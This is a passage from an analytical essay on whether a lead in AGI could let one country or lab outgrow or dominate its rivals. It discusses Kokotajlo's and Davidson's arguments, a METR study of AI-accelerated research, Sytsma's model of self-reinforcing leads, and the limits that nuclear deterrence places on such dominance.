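This agreement makes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument much less useful to a worried rival. If the rival asks what would happen if another country got strong AGI soon, they can offer little except their forecast that no country will. Strong AGI is a somewhat higher bar than most definitions of AGI, so ordinary delays might still apply for a time after AGI arrives. But *AI 2027* predicts that AI will stop being a normal technology somewhat before it reaches the higher bar.

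In a passage that Kapoor and colleagues quote, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself. Both camps think that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. Secrecy would also deprive rivals of the long warning that makes a leader that wins slowly less threatening.

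### How fast people and firms have adopted AI

Figures for the whole economy support the slow view. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labor productivity by less than one percentage point. Those numbers are now old, but in May 2026 they wrote in their reply to Thompson that he agreed the economy still looked normal. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

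Other figures are weak evidence of faster change. Generative AI reached those 40% of adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot, and that the comparison leaves out how many hours people spent using each. They do acknowledge substantial job losses in a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation.

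Software is the most likely exception to slow adoption. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor judged AI's effect on real-world programming to be modest, though hard to measure. That judgment is now more than a year old, and programmers face few of the limits that slow hospitals and carmakers. They can test new code automatically, withdraw it if it fails, and usually release it without asking a regulator. Much of AI research is done under similar conditions, and according to Kapoor and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic aim to automate that research fully. A leader could therefore use its lead to build better AI long before it could use it to build a larger economy or a stronger army.

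## Can a lead grow until rivals cannot resist?

A leader that is only a few months ahead could use its AI to build better AI, widening its lead until rivals cannot resist. This might happen without the sudden leap by one project that Hanson thinks so unlikely.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and later a co-author of *AI 2027*, made this case in 2019. He assumed for the sake of argument that AI would change the world gradually, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In the industrial era, he thought, a country 30 years ahead of all others could have conquered the world. At the faster pace, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common, he argued, and one company can keep a secret for a year more easily than a whole economy can keep one for decades.

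He later withdrew the argument, writing in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a highway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. AI projects behave like this only if each relies entirely on its own discoveries. If the leader makes 10% of its new ideas and takes the other 90% from public research, which its rivals can also use, its lead in time shrinks. Suppose a leader holds a year's worth of secret ideas at today's pace. Once everyone works ten times faster, a rival needs only about five weeks to come up with the same number.

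This supports Hanson's side on whether lags will shrink as growth speeds up, except perhaps for a leader that produces much of the world's progress and keeps it to itself. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose forecast of gradual change was Kokotajlo's starting point, agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

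### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, describes a route to dominance that involves no attack on anyone. If one economy is eight times the size of another and both grow at the same rate, it stays eight times the size. AGI could change this, because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would then produce more output. Growth would accelerate, and a bigger economy would pull away from a smaller one. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

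*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* sets how strongly size raises growth. An economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

In an invented example, a leading bloc has 60% of world output and grows at 3% a year, while the rest of the world has 40% and grows at 2%. The two neither trade with nor copy each other.

| Year | Leading bloc | Rest of the world | Leading bloc's share |
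|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

By year 30 the leading bloc is growing at 30% a year. The formula gives infinite output four months after year 33, so physical limits would have to slow growth before then. They would not necessarily do so before the bloc had most of the world's output.

Size helps the leader only if the leader starts with more than half of world output, because countries that trade with each other grow like a single economy. The United States has about a quarter, though it and its allies together have more than half. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

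Davidson finds one objection fairly convincing, which is that followers can copy what the leader had to invent. American companies would also have strong reasons to spread the technology abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. The quickest way to profit from AGI might be, for example, to have it direct German workers in German factories, and the first advanced robots would then be in Germany. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Such a bloc might have a commitment problem of its own, since a majority of its members could later restrict technology to outgrow the minority. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold the bloc together.

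Kokotajlo thinks copying will be a much weaker force. In comments on the forum LessWrong about *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he argued that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed, so if the leader is moving 100 times faster than normal, its product will be obsolete by the time foreign engineers understand it. Davidson replied that the foreign engineers would have AI too. But he granted that during a very fast intelligence explosion, being six months behind might be like facing 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that copying might then be too slow.

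They still disagreed about the physical economy. Davidson expects followers to get AI nearly as good as the leader's once software progress slows, which would give them time to catch up if factories and robots take many more years to multiply. Kokotajlo expects the leader to own more than half of the useful physical capital within those first months. Neither man has much evidence to support a forecast about mines, machine tools and power plants.

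### One lab's acceleration

There is now some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. The evaluation organization METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, and published its findings on November 5, 2026. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures. On an index that combines many tests into one score, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year, and since October 2025 they have been gaining about 29. METR put the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, though other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but the public version of the study omits the evidence for this.

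METR also guessed that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this, in the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI is speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its pace without AI. That is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All the forecasters, including Kokotajlo, now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the earlier pace with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted version.

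These figures make an intelligence explosion more plausible than it was a year ago, but they measure one lab's speed, not its lead over rivals. If a rival three months behind gets the same speed-up three months later, it is still three months behind, though each month now represents about twice as much progress.

### When a lead feeds on itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND economist Tobias Sytsma models when a lead fades and when it grows. The title is his term for a state of competition in which an early economic lead widens by itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

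The model tracks a technology gap, *x* (how much better the leader's AI is), and a deployment gap, *z* (how much more the leader uses AI in its economy). Both are logarithms, so zero means equality and a doubling of the gap squares the ratio between the two sides. In the simplest case, with plenty of chips and investment that responds quickly, the yearly changes are

change in *x* = λx · *x* + β · *z*

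change in *z* = ρ · *x* + λz · *z*.

If λx and λz are negative, they are the rates at which each gap fades as the follower copies and catches up. β measures how much the leader's AI improves through wider use, and ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use. When both gaps fade on their own, a lead widens only if

βρ > λxλz.

Suppose λx is −0.14, so that the technology gap would halve in about five years, and λz is −0.2, so that the deployment gap would halve in about three and a half. Their product is 0.028. If β and ρ are both 0.2, the lead widens, because their product, 0.04, is larger. A technology gap of 1, held steady, would sustain a deployment gap of 0.2/0.2, or 1. That deployment gap would sustain a technology gap of 0.2/0.14, or about 1.43, which is larger than the original. If β is only 0.1, the resulting technology gap is about 0.71, and the lead fades.

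Both outcomes arrive slowly. In the first case, the log gap takes about 22 years to double. A leader that began 1.5 times as rich as its rival would then be 2.25 times as rich, and it would take about 75 years from the start to become 100 times as rich. In the second case, the log gap takes about 27 years to halve. After five years, the leader would be about 1.6 times as rich in the first case and 1.4 times in the second, a small difference that a worried rival would find hard to detect.

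In the model, an intelligence explosion means that λx is positive. The technology gap then grows faster as it widens, and the lead increases whatever the values of β and ρ. At a λx of 0.5, the technology gap alone would double in less than a year and a half. Chip shortages limit how widely the leader can use its AI, but they can also protect the leader, because a richer leader can add computing capacity faster than the follower can.

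Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The lead faded in about 20% of them. Between 39% and 62% produced a 100-fold income gap within 20 years, depending on how long the initial head start lasted and how fast capital adjusted. Of the runs that reached this gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion.

These shares are not forecasts, and Sytsma does not claim they are. He drew λx uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, a range that builds an intelligence explosion into 62.5% of the draws. He drew β and ρ from between 0 and 1, with no historical evidence to narrow the range. If both are at the midpoint, 0.5, their product is 0.25, about nine times what was needed for the lead to widen in the example above.

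The upper limit for λx matters most. To get it, Sytsma assumed that only the leader automates AI research, that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress counts towards the quality of the technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up never leaks to followers. If only 5% stayed with the leader, the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 0.1, and only a quarter of the draws would be self-reinforcing. The model can't settle the dispute over leaks, but it shows that the results depend heavily on how much leaks, and that a lead can widen without an intelligence explosion, though rarely to such extremes.

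Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A strong package of measures against the leader's computing, supply chains and learning prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. Earlier action worked better, so a rival that expects an intelligence explosion has reason to act while the gap is still small, which is the incentive behind preventive war.

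### Whether wealth is enough

Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not imply the power to coerce, and Davidson sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force. Even a 100-fold economic gap might not let the leader give orders to a nuclear-armed state. The American economy is already hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States has not made North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Those weapons are only part of the explanation, because North Korea can also shell Seoul with ordinary artillery and borders China.

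Fearon's contribution to Kreps and colleagues, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", argues that to dominate a nuclear power, the leader would need either a first strike that reliably destroys the other side's weapons or a defense that stops whatever survives. Fearon thinks AGI will provide neither, because both tasks are enormously complex and nobody can rehearse them under real conditions. The rival can also add decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

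A hypothetical example shows how demanding a first strike is. If a rival has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, three will survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 5%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.97% per warhead. The chances might not be independent, because one hidden flaw in the rival's command system could disable every missile at once. But an attacker that relied on such a flaw would risk retaliation against its own cities if its untried method failed.

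Leopold Aschenbrenner disagrees, arguing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the military advantage from superintelligence would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Better sensors could find missile submarines and mobile launchers, and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage the weapons before launch. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that the first state with superintelligence could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a review of their paper, lists advanced drone swarms, new kinds of electromagnetic pulse and decisive cyber weapons among the "superweapons" that could bring this about. But Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to sabotage a project that seems close to such a monopoly.

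None of these weapons exists in the form the argument needs, and a list of possible weapons is not evidence that they would work together, the first time, against every warhead. Fearon's argument is the more convincing one for any leader whose advantage resembles those of the past. His case is less secure if the intelligence explosion is as fast as Kokotajlo expects. Kokotajlo thinks that a six-month lead at 100 times the normal pace would be like a 50-year lead in military technology, and a defender would then have to choose decoys to fool sensors it could not imagine. Some countermeasures, such as moving trucks at random or sending orders by courier, need no advanced technology, but nobody knows whether they would be enough.

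Mueller's point about beliefs applies to nuclear deterrents too. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear forces.

If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons limit how much a rival can lose, however rich the leader becomes. Only nine states have them. Some of the others have a nuclear-armed ally, but if that ally is the AGI leader, they depend on the leader for protection. A leader could invade or coerce an unprotected state without facing the danger Fearon describes, and such a state would have little time to build a deterrent once it saw the lead growing.

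Nuclear weapons also protect their owners better against conquest than against smaller losses. A threat to destroy the leader's cities is believable when a country's survival is at stake, but much less so in a dispute over tariffs, technical standards, a reef or the politics of a neighboring state. The leader could win many such disputes in a row without any one of them justifying nuclear war. Fearon himself worries that AGI could help outsiders undermine a society from within, without invading it.

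The largest such dispute might be over space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson suggests that a country with a temporary economic lead could make it permanent by claiming the solar system's resources first. It could do this without crossing anyone's border. A rival could threaten nuclear war over the first solar collectors, but they would hardly seem worth a war. If it waited too long, the leader would no longer need anything from Earth.
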